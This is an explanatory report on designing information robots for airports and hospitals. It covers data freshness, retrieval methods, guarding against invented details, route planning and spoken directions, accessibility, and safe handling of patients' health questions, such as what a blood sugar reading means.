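Rebooking causes a less obvious problem. When a clinic moves an appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, some systems change the date in the existing record, while others mark that record "cancelled" and create a new one. In the second kind of system, a search for the patient's next appointment that ignores the status will return the Tuesday appointment, with a real room and a real doctor's name.

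Advice based on queue lengths goes out of date faster than an appointment does, because queues can change within minutes. Beijing Shijitan Hospital lends patients a device that gives such advice and has a check-in button that changes the record. Because the device stays with the patient, it can update its advice when the queues change, whereas a robot at the entrance cannot reach someone who has walked away.

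### The right flight on the wrong day

A flight number alone doesn't identify a flight, because airlines use the same number every day. When Borghart matched arriving aircraft with their departures, he rejected any pair more than 23.5 hours apart, partly to avoid picking up the next day's flight.

An information robot needs a similar rule. It is safer to search for the flight nearest in time that has the right number and hasn't left yet than to search for the flight number and today's date. Suppose a flight due out at 23:50 on Monday is running an hour late, and a passenger asks about it at 00:20 on Tuesday. A search by today's date will find Tuesday night's flight, on time at 23:50 and perhaps from another gate. The robot will tell the passenger that she has more than 23 hours to wait when she has half an hour, even though its answer matches a real record. The safer search is possible at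 Schiphol because the airport's feed has a field for the actual departure time.

Codeshares cause a different failure. Several airlines can sell seats on the same flight, each under its own flight number. Schiphol's feed lists the main flight and its codeshares separately, so software that searches only the main numbers won't find the flight if a passenger's ticket shows a codeshare number. The robot may then tell her that her flight doesn't exist, even if it is already boarding.

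People also shorten their questions. In *Evaluating the Performance of RAG Methods for Conversational AI*, Li, Kerbusch and colleagues (2025) built a question-answering system for staff at Schiphol, who ask questions such as "At what gate is the 144?" or "Where is the delta?" "B24" could be a gate for buses or a parking position. The system first sorted each unclear question into one of six types, with about 90 per cent accuracy on 220 questions, and asked for more detail when it couldn't find a gate number. Passengers know less of the jargon than gate planners, but they are probably just as likely to leave out the airline code or the date.

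### Three ways to compose the reply

Once the software has a record, the simplest way to answer is to use it to fill the gaps in a fixed sentence, or template: "Flight [number] to [city] leaves from gate [gate] at [time]." The software can't invent a destination because it doesn't generate new text. Staff can also check every sentence beforehand. Twenty templates in fifty languages make a thousand sentences, a large but finite amount to translate.

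Templates fail when the question doesn't fit them. A traveller who asks whether she has time to eat gets a gate and a departure time and must work out the rest. If the gate field is empty, a carelessly written template produces "leaves from gate at 14:10". If the template is filled from the wrong record, the answer sounds as certain as a correct one.

The second way is to retrieve text and give it to a language model, which writes the reply. The model can handle the question about eating and answer in the visitor's own language, but the search has to find the right record among thousands that look nearly identical. Li and colleagues compared search methods on Schiphol's data. A keyword search ranked the right record first 86.5 per cent of the time and always placed it in the top ten. A search by similarity of meaning, which many general-purpose retrieval systems use, never ranked it first.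 This is unsurprising, since two flight numbers that differ by one digit have practically the same "meaning" but refer to different flights. A deployer offered a ready-made document retrieval system should ask the supplier which kind of search it uses for flights.

In the third design, the model turns the question into a database query instead of reading through records. The database returns the matching entries, and the model puts them into words. Li and colleagues tried this with an ordinary database of tables, queried in SQL, and with a graph database, which stores flights, gates and airlines as linked points. The table gives the best results for each approach, all with OpenAI's GPT-4 for the simple questions.

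| How the system found the answer | Simple questions answered correctly | Questions needing a second step |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, then the model reads the records | 84–85% | 9% |
| Model writes an SQL query | 81% | 6% |
| Model writes a graph query | 91% | 69% |

To answer "What time does DL0123's connecting flight arrive at the ramp?", the system must first find the connecting flight and then look up its time. The graph does far better on such questions because the data already links the two flights. However, the samples are small. There were about 30 of these harder questions, and the percentages for the two query methods on simple questions are consistent with a test of 47 questions, which would mean the methods differed by five answers.

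Some query errors are easy to catch and others nearly impossible. If the model misspells a column name, the database returns an error, and the robot can apologise or ask again. But a query that leaves out the date runs normally and may return a flight from last week. For an information desk, the difference between a wrong answer and no answer matters more than the ten-point difference between SQL and the graph. Li and colleagues marked each answer only as correct or incorrect, so their figures don't show how many of the SQL failures would have sent a passenger to the wrong gate and how many would have produced no answer.

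For questions about gates and times, combining these methods seems to work better than using any one alone. The language model interprets the visitor's question, a fixed query written by an engineer fetches the record, and a template states the gate and time. The model can then add a sentence about the coffee. The query always includes the date and status, so the model can't omit them.

### Details that are in no record

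Li and colleagues found invented details in about 10 per cent of the replies they examined from plain retrieval, even after giving the model 20 worked examples. These details were mainly destinations that were not in the data, and they occurred mostly in replies to complex or ambiguous questions. The researchers suspect that the prompts contained too much information. Another possible cause they give is that flight numbers are reused, so the model's training data may have included the same number for another route.

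The figure is rough. Li and colleagues write that an exact rate is hard to calculate and that invented information was uncommon overall. They saw fewer cases with the two query methods but give no rate for them. The test also used old, fixed data, so it included no live delays or gate changes. GPT-4 is several generations behind the models of late 2026, which probably invent less when the answer is in the data they are given. It is less clear how much newer models help when the answer is missing, which is the more dangerous case.

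*Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues, 2025) collects short first-hand accounts of failures that researchers rarely publish. In one, a team was building a robot to talk to passengers on board public transport. A hidden operator controlled the robot, but typing replies to unexpected questions took too long, so the team tried using a language model for those. They gave the model background on its role in the experiment.

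When the testers asked the robot why it was in the vehicle, it consistently made up details about the experiment. When they asked who the researchers were, it gave names and email addresses of people who didn't exist, with affiliations that a passenger would have found plausible. It also listed research questions without being asked. The team had expected small talk or harmless filler. They told the model not to make up details, but its purpose was to answer questions nobody had prepared answers for. They eventually went back to typing and accepted the delays.

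The account gives no count of questions or errors, and the team found the problem in testing, before it affected any passengers. But the same mechanism applies at an airport. If the gate field is empty because the airline hasn't assigned a gate yet, and the software passes the record to the model with an instruction to be helpful, the model will either give an unhelpful reply or make up a plausible gate.

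Taking that choice away from the model is more reliable. Ordinary code can check whether the gate field is empty and, if it is, send a fixed reply: "The airline has not announced the gate yet. It will appear on the board." Code can also compare every gate, time and flight number in a generated reply with the record, and block the reply if one doesn't match. This would catch an invented gate or an unsupported "five-minute walk", but not a correct reading of the wrong record or a reply that misstates a rule in words, as Air Canada's website chatbot did with a refund policy.

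Deployers can predict many of the gaps in a robot's information. In another account from Axelsson and colleagues, a supermarket robot recommended a wine, and the customer asked where to find it. The robot had no shelf locations and could name only the general category, which left two shelves to search. The customer ignored the recommendation and picked another bottle. Nothing the robot told him was false, but it lacked the answer to an obvious next question. Similarly, a passenger who learns that her flight is late will ask why and whether she will make her connection, and the flight record may not contain either answer.

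Generated replies can also be irrelevant when the question is unclear. At a university panel, a researcher greeted a museum's robot in a noisy room and asked what it could do. It replied, "I love you, too." A template system that found no match would have stayed silent or asked her to repeat the question.

### How long an answer stays correct

A reply can be right when the robot gives it and wrong when the traveller reaches the gate. If changes to a flight's gate come at random, at an average rate of r per hour, the expected number in t hours is rt and the chance of no change at all is e^(−rt). So, with t as the time between reading the record and acting on it:

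chance of a change = 1 − e^(−rt)

Suppose a flight's gate changes at an illustrative rate of 0.1 an hour, or once every ten hours on average, and the traveller reaches the gate half an hour after the robot reads the record. The chance of a change in that time is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 4.9 per cent, so roughly one traveller in twenty would walk to the wrong gate.

That half hour has two parts, which need different remedies. Suppose the robot's copy of the schedule was five minutes old when it answered, and the passenger then took 25 minutes to reach the gate. There is a 0.8 per cent chance that the gate had already changed when the robot answered, and a 4.1 per cent chance that it changes during the next 25 minutes. A perfect live feed would therefore remove only about a sixth of the risk. If the robot instead copied the schedule once a day, at 06:00, an answer given at 14:00 would have a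 55 per cent chance of already being out of date, assuming the same rate of gate changes.

Real rates are hard to find. *Robust model for operational stand and gate planning Schiphol* (Käller, 2019) cites an estimate that 40 per cent of flights at Schiphol change stand at least once after the plan is made the day before. The formula can use this figure, although it counts stand changes rather than gate changes and doesn't show when they happen. The table spreads the same 40 per cent over three different periods before the flight.

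| Changes spread over the last | Rate per hour | Chance of a change in 5 minutes | Chance of a change in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.021 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 6 hours | 0.085 | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| 3 hours | 0.170 | 1.4% | 8.2% |

The illustrative rate of 0.1 an hour is close to the middle row. The last two rows are probably more realistic for a busy airport, because delays only become known on the day. Other airports may differ a lot. For example, one with mostly leased gates and spare capacity could have far fewer changes.

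The formula also assumes a steady rate, which is its weakest point. Borghart found peaks in Schiphol's gate changes during a strike and in fog and snow. At a hypothetical rate of 0.5 changes an hour on such a day, the half-hour risk would be 22 per cent, and the queue at the robot would be at its longest. An airport can deliberately lower the rate. The planning model that Borghart proposed allows no gate changes in the last hour before an aircraft arrives, and only moves within the same pier between one and four hours before arrival. A traveller with an outdated gate would then at least be in the right part of the terminal. Planners can't always keep to these limits; AF1030, for example, changed stand after it had landed.

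If the robot's data is already out of date when it answers, the remedies are technical. The airport can send each change to the robot as it happens instead of waiting for a request. The software can set a maximum age for data, perhaps two minutes for gates and a day for restaurant hours, and not give a gate if its copy is older than that. If the feed fails, the robot should say so and direct passengers to the departure board.

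If the gate changes after the traveller has walked off, she has to get the new information somewhere else. The simplest solution is to add a short reminder to the answer: "Gate B18 at the moment. Please check the board near security." A code on the screen that opens the live flight page on her phone is better still. Deutsche Bahn's Kiana, an information column at Berlin's airport that uses a language model, shows a code leading to the railway's app or website because it can't sell tickets itself. Between 5 and 10 per cent of its users bought a ticket that way, according to heise online's *AI assistant "Kiana"*, so a deployer shouldn't count on everyone scanning a code. A spoken reminder takes two seconds and reaches everyone who can hear it.

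### The Nuremberg trial

Some robots work without a network connection. In 2026 Nuremberg's airport and the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits tested a small humanoid in the departure hall that answered questions about parking, restaurants and check-in counters in several languages. Nuremberg Airport's *Offline AI-powered information* describes three models that the researchers had shrunk to run on the device: a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech program. The language model draws on a retrieval system that Fraunhofer filled with information about the airport, and the robot keeps answering if the Wi-Fi fails.

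Working without a network suits the questions the robot took, because car parks stay in place and a week-old restaurant list is nearly always good enough. Gates can change at short notice, and a robot without a network can't receive the update, however good its models are. The airport's release doesn't mention live flight data. Check-in counters fall in between, since airlines can switch them from one day to the next. A deployer could combine the two designs by keeping speech and general information on the device and using a narrow connection only for flight records. If the connection dropped, the robot could no longer give current gate information but could still direct people to the car park.

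The trial was meant to test how well the robot performed and whether travellers would accept it, and the partners planned to present the results at the airport on 24 June. The release contains no error rate for any of the three models and no count of wrong answers. Airport World's *Nuremberg Airport trials robot assistant for passengers* reports that the robot "successfully answered questions", also without figures. Compressing a language model usually reduces its accuracy, so the error rate is what another airport would most want to see before copying the design.

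A similar design is planned for hospitals. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a sister institute, describes a Pepper robot for an emergency department's waiting area, with a language model on a local server. Its answers draw on both retrieval and fine-tuning, meaning further training on the hospital's own material. Fine-tuning can teach a model a department's vocabulary, but it is poorly suited to facts that change. If a clinic moves to another floor, staff can correct a retrieved document in a minute, but a location learned in training stays in the model until someone retrains it.

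## Directions to a gate or a clinic

A traveller who knows that her flight leaves from B18 still has to find the gate. To direct her, the robot's software must choose a route and describe it in words she can remember while she walks. If the map is out of date or the wording is confusing, she may get lost.

### Finding a route

Before software can search a floor plan for a route, someone has to turn the drawing into a graph of points joined by lines. The points mark places where a walker has to make a decision, such as a corridor junction, a lift entrance or the door of a clinic. The lines are the stretches between them, each with a length. A staircase or a lift is a line between two floors.

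A search program then looks for the shortest path through the graph. One common method, A* (pronounced "A star"), keeps a list of partly explored routes and always extends the one with the lowest estimated total:

estimated total = distance covered so far + straight-line distance still to go

If one route has covered 40 metres and ends 60 metres from the gate in a straight line, its estimated total is 100 metres. If another has covered 30 metres but ends 85 metres away, its total is 115. The program extends the first route because its total is lower. No real route is shorter than a straight line, so the estimate is never too high, and the first complete route to have the lowest total is therefore the shortest one in the graph. For a graph the size of an airport terminal, the search takes a fraction of a second.

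The "shortest" route depends on whether a system measures distance or counts rooms. *LLM-Guided Agentic Floor Plan Parsing for Accessible Indoor Navigation* (Ayanzadeh and Oates, 2026) describes a system for blind and low-vision people that finds the path through the fewest rooms, regardless of distance. Fewer rooms usually means fewer doors and simpler directions, but the walk may be longer.

### The path to Conference Room 3800

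*Directions Robot* (Bohus, Saw and Horvitz, 2014) explains how a robot can turn a route into spoken directions. The robot, a small tabletop humanoid opposite the lifts in a Microsoft office building, used the A* search algorithm to find routes to offices, meeting rooms and toilets. The table shows what its software did when a visitor asked for Conference Room 3800.

| Path from the search | What the software does | What the robot says |
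|---|---|---|
| 7 feet at the start | Skips it as too short to mention | Nothing |
| 43 feet, then 40 feet after a slight bend | Merges them into one walk of 83 feet | "Go to the end of this hallway", while pointing along it |
| 31 feet after a right turn | Adds "for a bit", because the walk covers only a short part of the hallway | "Turn right and keep walking down the hallway for a bit" |
| 2 feet to the right | Counts the doors on that side | The room "will be the first room on your right" |

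Without the merging step, the robot would have mentioned a nine-degree bend that the visitor might not notice. On very long routes, it stopped after a set number of steps, pointed towards the destination and said which wing the room was in. If the room was on another floor, the robot tilted its arm up or down towards it.

Pointing works best for the first stretch, because the robot and the visitor can both see the corridor. Later turns are harder to show. A robot that faces the visitor has its right arm on her left, so if it raises that arm as it says "right", it points the wrong way. The designer can swap the arms to match the visitor's view or have the robot turn to face the same way she does. It is unclear how much this helps. Bohus and colleagues cite one study in which gestures made from the listener's viewpoint reduced errors when people repeated the directions, and another, with a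 human guide, that found no significant difference.

Naming a landmark that the visitor will see after the turn is a useful backup. If the robot says "turn right, towards the pharmacy" and she turns left, she can tell that she has gone wrong because she doesn't see the pharmacy.

### What happened at Microsoft

Pointing caused a problem the researchers hadn't expected. Visitors looked where the robot pointed, and the software sometimes misclassified this as leaving. The robot then ended the conversation partway through its directions. In the second of the two weeks studied, it cut short 22 per cent of conversations for this or similar reasons, such as a visitor turning to a companion. The rate was 28 per cent when two or more people were present and 14 per cent when a visitor was alone.

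In that week, visitors asked the robot 154 questions about places in the building. It had answered 83 per cent of them correctly by the end of the conversation, sometimes after several repeats. Most people were trying it out. The researchers judged that only 23 per cent of the 138 conversations with such questions (about 32) came from a real need. The robot gave correct directions in all the conversations that did.

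This perfect score may overstate the robot's accuracy. The researchers classed a conversation as a test of the robot rather than a real request if the visitor came back repeatedly or didn't walk off after getting directions. A visitor with a real request might do either if the robot had misunderstood them, so the rule may have excluded some failures from the score. Bohus and colleagues also write that they had not yet assessed how effective the directions were, so the study doesn't show how many visitors found their room.

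About 22 per cent of conversations included a remark or question outside the robot's subject. Some were small talk, such as "You're cute". Others were questions that seemed reasonable to the people asking, such as where to find someone in another building or "Where can I eat?" The speech recogniser could recognise only expected phrases, so at worst it misinterpreted such remarks as requests for a room. A current language model can handle the small talk, but to answer "Where can I eat?" it still needs data on what people can do in each place.

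### What visitors ask for

Satake and colleagues (2015), in *What should we know to develop an information robot?*, set out to find what that data should contain. They interviewed two employees at a shopping mall's information desk and 21 visitors, and sorted the visitors' requests into six kinds:

- the name of a place, including nicknames such as "KFC"
- an item, such as coffee or a phone charger
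- a category, such as Japanese restaurants
- a feature, such as a good view
- an activity, such as eating or playing
- the visitor's own state, such as "I'm hungry"

The desk staff hadn't mentioned the last kind, so perhaps people say such things more readily to a robot. The team built a map of 201 places: 84 shops, 75 facilities, 39 events and three buildings. They gave these places 3,345 nicknames, or about 17 each. They also marked landmarks along the routes by hand, so the robot could give directions such as "turn left at the bookshop".

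During the field trials, visitors made 435 requests. Independent coders judged 96.6 per cent of the replies correct, meaning that they contained the information requested and that it was right. Of the 15 failures, eight came from a nickname missing from the list. For a hospital, this suggests collecting the names that patients use, since someone referred for an "ECG" may ask for "the heart test".

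However, a human operator did the speech recognition, typing in what each visitor said without adding any knowledge of the mall. When Satake and colleagues tried automatic recognition in an earlier test, the robot answered only 19.8 per cent of 81 requests correctly. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, but the 96.6 per cent still measures the map and the dialogue rules rather than a complete robot.

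The larger problem was that many visitors said nothing to the robot. Its first version copied human staff by waiting for a question. One man stood in front of it, stepped to the side, watched it turn to follow him, stepped back and left after 30 seconds of silence. The team tried two changes in separate experiments.

| Experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The robot introduces itself and offers directions and recommendations (238 interactions) | 54.4% successful | 69.0% successful |
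| It asks "Where are you going?" instead of "What kind of recommendation do you wish?" (205 interactions) | 69.4% successful | 84.5% successful |

The rise from 54.4 to 84.5 per cent therefore spans two experiments. It seems fair to combine them because the second began with the same self-introduction that ended the first, and the two results for it are almost identical. An interaction counted as a success if the robot received a request and gave suitable information to someone who had stopped in front of it for more than three seconds. The visitor didn't have to reach the shop. The mall's main event hall was a five-minute walk away, so some people may well have got lost after an interaction that counted as a success.

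### How long a route people can remember

Few studies of spoken directions check whether people reach their destination. In *How Much is too Much*, N, Pramanick and Sarkar (2024) tested this with 27 people in an office building that none of them knew. Each participant watched a video of a talking avatar once, then tried to walk the route from memory while an experimenter followed five metres behind. Nobody could ask for help, and the experimenter stopped anyone who took longer than five minutes. The routes took about 75 to 90 seconds at a normal pace, and all of them included a change of floor.

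The researchers described every route in four, six and eight steps. Each step combined a direction to face, an action and a landmark. They expected four steps to work best, because psychologists estimate that people can hold about four items in mind at once.

| Steps in the description | Arrived | Average time of those who arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 of 27 (85%) | 92 seconds |
| 6 | 17 of 26 (65%) | 103 seconds |
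| 8 | 18 of 27 (67%) | 154 seconds |

The difference in arrivals could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), and six steps did no better than eight. The extra time with eight steps, however, was statistically significant. The participants were also in their twenties on average, had a university degree and worked for the same employer as two of the researchers. An anxious patient of 80 may remember fewer than four steps, so a hospital should test its directions with its own patients.

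The full descriptions had 10 to 14 steps, and the team shortened them by grouping steps. "Take the second turn" replaces a description of both junctions, and "go to the second floor" leaves the visitor to follow the signs to the stairs. But a short description is useless if it leaves out a turn that people can't guess. On one of the four routes, nobody who heard the four-step version arrived, though at most four people can have heard it, because only four failed with short descriptions across all the routes.

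Four steps is a sensible limit until someone runs a larger study. If a route needs more, the robot can direct the visitor to an intermediate point with a staffed desk or another screen, and send the full route to their phone.

### Choosing landmarks

Landmarks probably help, though there is little direct evidence from robots. In *FurNav*, Wilson, Schlosser and colleagues (2023) built a robot that looked up the shortest path in a graph database and filled in sentence templates. It gave some directions with landmarks ("turn right at the TV") and others with only the turns. Seven people followed the directions by drawing a line on a paper map. On average, they reached 2.3 of three destinations with landmarks and 1.6 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Drawing a route while listening also takes much less memory than walking it afterwards.

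Language models still often choose different landmarks from people. *Structured Maps for Landmark-Based Route Instructions with LLMs* (Matsumoto, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2026) compared models' choices with the landmarks in directions that Japanese restaurants had written for their customers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked the same landmark for a turn in 34 per cent of cases. For describing where the restaurant was, it picked the same landmark in 40 per cent of cases when given the map as an image and 55 per cent when given the same map as text with names and coordinates. Some of the landmarks that didn't match were equally good, so these figures understate the model's performance. But models trained for the task sometimes chose a landmark on the wrong side of the street, which could send a person the wrong way.

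An airport has only a few hundred junctions that matter, so staff can choose the landmarks themselves, as Satake and colleagues did. The landmarks should stay in place and remain visible. A coffee cart is a poor choice because it may be gone by the evening.

### Telling, showing and escorting

Most people seem content with spoken directions. Of the 20 mall visitors who told Satake and colleagues that they expected a robot to give directions, 16 wanted turn-by-turn instructions with pointing, three wanted the robot to take them there and one wanted a map. N and colleagues cite a field experiment in which maps and spoken descriptions worked equally well, and a robot with a screen can offer both.

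People escorted by a robot don't have to remember directions, but the robot can't help anyone else during the trip. If a gate is ten minutes away, a robot that goes there and back can serve three parties an hour, while one that stays at its desk and spends a minute on each can serve up to 60. Escorting therefore makes most sense for people who can't use spoken directions or a map. *BUDD-e* (2025) describes a robot that guided visually impaired volunteers at the Niguarda hospital in Milan from the main entrance to the cardiology department, with an optional detour to the coffee bar. The team had scanned and recorded the path in advance.

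Unplanned requests are harder for a guide robot. In *HODAgent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a visitor change the destination while the robot is moving. On a real humanoid, it passed 92 per cent of single-ability tests but only 63.3 per cent of complete tasks. A failed escort may leave a blind patient in an unfamiliar corridor, whereas a visitor using a desk robot is still at the desk if it fails. People may also follow a robot that is going the wrong way, even in an emergency.

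### Lifts, locked doors and security

A shortest-path search gives reliable directions only if its graph is accurate. If a corridor closed this morning and the graph still includes it, the program will send people to a barrier. The data must include a separate entry for each kind of obstacle.

| Obstacle | Change to the graph |
|---|---|
| Corridor closed for repairs | Remove the line until the corridor reopens |
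| Door locked at night | Give the line opening hours |
| Lift out of service | Remove the lift on every floor, using a live feed or a report from staff |
| Visitor uses a wheelchair | Search without stairs, escalators and narrow passages |
| Airport security | Make the exit one-way and open the entrance only to people with a boarding pass |

Security boundaries are easy to overlook because they look like ordinary doors on a floor plan. Suppose a traveller at the gates asks for a pharmacy, and the nearest one is 80 metres away on the public side of the exit. A route search that treats the exit as an ordinary door will send her through it. She will then have to queue at security again to get back, and may miss her flight if it is boarding.

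A camera may detect a wheelchair but not a heart condition or a bad knee. The robot should therefore ask visitors whether they would like to avoid stairs, or give everyone the step-free lift route when it is only slightly longer. An extra ten metres takes most people less than ten seconds to walk. Checking for narrow passages is also easy to automate, and the system that Ayanzadeh and Oates built flags gaps of less than 90 centimetres.

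If the only lift is broken, a search for a step-free route finds nothing, and badly designed software may default to the ordinary route up the stairs. The robot should instead tell the visitor that the lift is out of service and call a member of staff, regardless of what accessibility law requires of the building.

Researchers have rarely tested these situations indoors. *Map2Route* (2026), a test of route planning from spoken-style requests across 40 indoor scenes, leaves out changing conditions and buildings with several floors. A deployer can test this itself by marking a corridor as closed or a lift as out of service in the data, then asking the robot for a route that would normally use it.

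### Language models without a route planner

*Towards a Method for LLM-enabled Indoor Navigation* (Coffrini, Zadenoori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can give directions from a picture of the floor plan, without a graph. GPT-4 was given the public maps of Bergamo airport, Bologna airport and a shopping mall, and about half of its instructions (94 of 186) were correct. It got 59 per cent right at Bologna and 38 per cent at Bergamo, which also has a simple layout with one main corridor. The researchers blame the lower score on the many icons and labels on the Bergamo map.

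Some wrong instructions misplaced a landmark rather than giving a wrong turn. In the mall, for example, the model's directions put a shop on the user's left when it was on the right. The user might still arrive, but Coffrini and colleagues point out that such a mistake can make people think they are going the wrong way and turn back.

The chance of an error also grows with the number of instructions in a route. If each instruction is correct with probability p, independently of the others, all n are correct with probability p^n. At Bologna's 59 per cent, a five-instruction route would be entirely correct about 7 per cent of the time. To get nine in ten such routes right, a model would need about 98 per cent accuracy on each instruction.

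Newer models read simple maps much better. In *MapReason-OSM*, Venkatanarayanan and Isaac (2026) gave seven models street maps with labelled junctions and checked each route against a hidden graph. On simple routes, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 both gave a permitted route 98 per cent of the time. This fell to 56 and 57 per cent when a street was closed, and to 74 and 70 per cent when the route had to avoid stairs, as it would for people with wheelchairs or walkers. Answers also changed with the zoom level, although the labels stayed the same. Even the most consistent model gave the same answer at both zoom levels only about 73 per cent of the time.

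Choosing a path from a camera image, which matters for escorting, is harder still. *EgoPathBench* (Zhao, Chen and Yang, 2026) tested ten models on pictures of rooms with numbered points on the floor. GPT-6 Astra did best. It found a complete route to the target in 41.7 per cent of cases when it could ignore the robot's width, but in only 10 per cent when the path had to leave room for a robot 60 centimetres wide. It often judged single steps correctly but failed to put together a whole route.

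Training on maps raised a small open model's score on EgoPathBench from 3.9 to 38.9, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 35.6. *MURIS* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also reports substantial gains from training on nearly 187,000 examples from indoor maps. Models may therefore catch up soon, but there seems to be no published test in which people followed directions from one of the latest models through a real terminal.

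A route planner is fast, needs little computation and is exact for the graph it has. Making the graph takes more work, and a language model can help with that. Ayanzadeh and Oates used one to extract the graph from a floor plan, a search program to find the path, and the model again to write the directions. A sighted evaluator then listened to the directions while walking 39 routes on one floor of a university building, and completed 30 without a wrong turn or a hazard. Directions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working without a graph, had succeeded on 23.

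The full system still failed on five of the 13 longest routes, and on eight of 13 on a more complex floor. One cause was that the software misread the position of room labels, so the search used a faulty graph. A person who knows the building should therefore check an extracted graph before visitors rely on it. *Floorplan2Guide* (2025) describes a simpler system that gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet five worked examples. The system's reported success rates in the same building match those of the 30 completed routes, so the additional software may contribute less than it seems.

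*Grid2Guide* (2025) divides the work more strictly, using A* to find the route and a small language model only to put it into words. The model can still name the wrong room or write "left" for "right". Ayanzadeh and Oates's software checks that every room in the directions lies on the computed path and generates the directions again if one doesn't. A similar check could compare each "left" and "right" with the angle of the turn in the path, to catch a reversed turn before the robot says it.

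## Answers about health

Hospitals buy information robots mostly to give directions, but patients also ask them about their illnesses. *Performance Review of Intelligent Guidance Robot at the Outpatient Clinic Setting* (Ma, Meng and Ding, 2021) reports what visitors asked a guide robot in the main outpatient lobby of a Shenzhen hospital over 20 days in November 2019. Of the questions the robot answered, 27 per cent (about 170 a day) were requests for medical information and 20 per cent were for directions to a clinic.

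The questions ranged from "what is a hernia?" to "my blood sugar is 180, what does it mean?" A robot can safely answer the first from a leaflet, but for the second it needs information about the patient that he hasn't mentioned.

| Kind of question | Example | What a safe answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital procedure | "Does the hospital provide hepatitis vaccination?" | The hospital's current rules and services |
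| General education | "What is a hernia?" | An accurate text in plain language |
| Choice of department | "Which clinic do I need for a numb hand?" | The patient's symptoms and age, and a check for emergencies |
| Personal reading | "My blood sugar is 180, what does it mean?" | The circumstances of the test and the patient's medical history |
| Signs of an emergency | "My chest hurts and I can't catch my breath" | A member of staff, immediately |

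People don't always ask for the information they need. Someone who asks what a hernia is may be a student, or may have a painful lump in the groin and be vomiting, which could mean he needs surgery that day. The software should therefore first check every question for signs of an emergency, and the answer about hernias should include the warning signs even if the visitor didn't ask for them.

### Choosing a department

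Many patients in China go to a large hospital without a referral from a family doctor. They may arrive not knowing which specialty they need, and nurses in the lobby usually direct them. Meng, Liu and Ma repeated the count at the Shenzhen hospital in November 2022 with an upgraded robot (*Optimizing Voice Recognition Informatic Robots for Effective Communication in Outpatient Settings*, 2023). Questions about where to go for a health problem were the second most common, after questions about directions.

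Neither study reports how often the robot chose the right department. This omission is serious because a patient sent to the wrong clinic may wait hours before a doctor redirects them to another queue. If, hypothetically, a robot directed 300 patients a day and got one in twenty wrong, it would send 15 of them to the wrong clinic.

Sending a patient to the wrong department can be dangerous as well as waste time. Suppose a man of 60 says that his left shoulder aches and asks for orthopaedics. He has probably strained it, but a heart attack can also cause pain there. Before directing him, the robot should check whether he is also sweating, short of breath or tight in the chest. It can list these symptoms on its screen above a single "yes" button, so that he doesn't have to describe them aloud in front of others in the queue. If he has none of them and the choice is still unclear, general medicine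 is a sensible default.

Before putting the robot into service, a hospital could use its own records to test whether the robot sends patients to the right department. It would need a few hundred past patients' complaints in their own words, along with the department that finally treated each patient. It should separately count the emergencies that the robot sent to an ordinary clinic, since a good average could hide them.

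### "My blood sugar is 180, what does it mean?"

Ma and colleagues don't report how the robot answered this question. A good answer depends on the unit, the time since the patient last ate, whether he has diabetes and how he feels.

Laboratories measure blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) or millimoles per litre (mmol/L). One mmol/L equals about 18 mg/dL, so 180 mg/dL is about 10 mmol/L. Chinese hospitals normally use mmol/L, but 180 mmol/L would be far too high for anyone still able to walk, so the patient almost certainly meant mg/dL. Perhaps he had a home meter set to American units.

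Other numbers are more ambiguous. On the question site HealthTap (2021), someone asked about a blood sugar of 18.1 after dinner. One doctor took this as mg/dL, which would be dangerously low, and replied that it was "not compatible with consciousness". Another took it as mmol/L, which made it about 325 mg/dL and quite high. A robot given a number without a unit should therefore ask for the unit or have the patient hold the printout up to its camera, which also avoids mishearing.

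Even when the unit is known, the same reading can mean very different things. The table applies diagnostic thresholds from the American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025) and treatment goals from its *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024). The inpatient row comes from NEJM Clinician's summary of the association's 2026 guidance for hospitals.

| The patient's situation | What 180 mg/dL means |
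|---|---|
| No known diabetes, no food for at least eight hours | Above the diagnostic threshold of 126, though a second abnormal result usually has to confirm it |
| No known diabetes, an hour after lunch, no symptoms | Not enough for a diagnosis, but a reason to arrange a proper test |
| Known diabetes, one to two hours after a meal | Just above the usual goal, which is below 180 |
| Known diabetes, before a meal | Well above the usual goal of 80 to 130 |
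| Pregnant, one hour into a 75-gram glucose test | Enough to diagnose gestational diabetes |
| Hospital inpatient, second such reading within 24 hours | A reason to start or strengthen treatment |
| Known diabetes, with vomiting, dehydration or confusion | A possible emergency |

A robot is most likely to get the last row wrong, because the blood sugar reading looks mild. Diabetic ketoacidosis is a life-threatening condition in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Most people who develop it have very high blood sugar, but about 10 per cent have less than 200 mg/dL, according to the American Diabetes Association. Pregnancy, eating little and diabetes medicines called SGLT2 inhibitors can contribute to this lower-sugar form. A robot that relied only on the reading could therefore reassure a patient who needs treatment within hours.

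### A poor reply, an adequate one and a call for help

A poor reply might be: "A blood sugar of 180 is slightly high, but that is common after eating. Try to cut down on sugar and drink plenty of water." Each part is reasonable for some patients, but the robot has replied without asking whether this patient has just eaten, has diabetes or has any symptoms. If he is drinking a lot because he is seriously ill, the advice about water makes the drinking seem like part of the cure.

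An adequate reply puts the warning first, in case the man asking walks away early: "If you are vomiting, confused or very thirsty, press the red button and a nurse will come. Otherwise, 180 may be acceptable soon after a meal if you have diabetes, but it is too high on an empty stomach. Please show the result to your doctor or a nurse today." This takes about 20 seconds to say. He learns why the number alone isn't enough and what to do next, but the reply doesn't interpret his result.

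The robot could also ask the missing questions on its screen and choose the matching row of the table. The answer would be more useful, but it would depend on the patient knowing whether he has diabetes and when he last ate. The robot would also be interpreting a personal result, which may bring its software under medical-device rules.

If he adds that he has type 1 diabetes and has been sick since last night, the robot should stop explaining and say, "You may need urgent care. Please sit down here." At the same time, the software should send the nurses an alert with the robot's location and the patient's words. The robot should say that a nurse is on the way only after one has accepted the alert. Until then, it can tell him that it is calling for help and ask people nearby to fetch someone.

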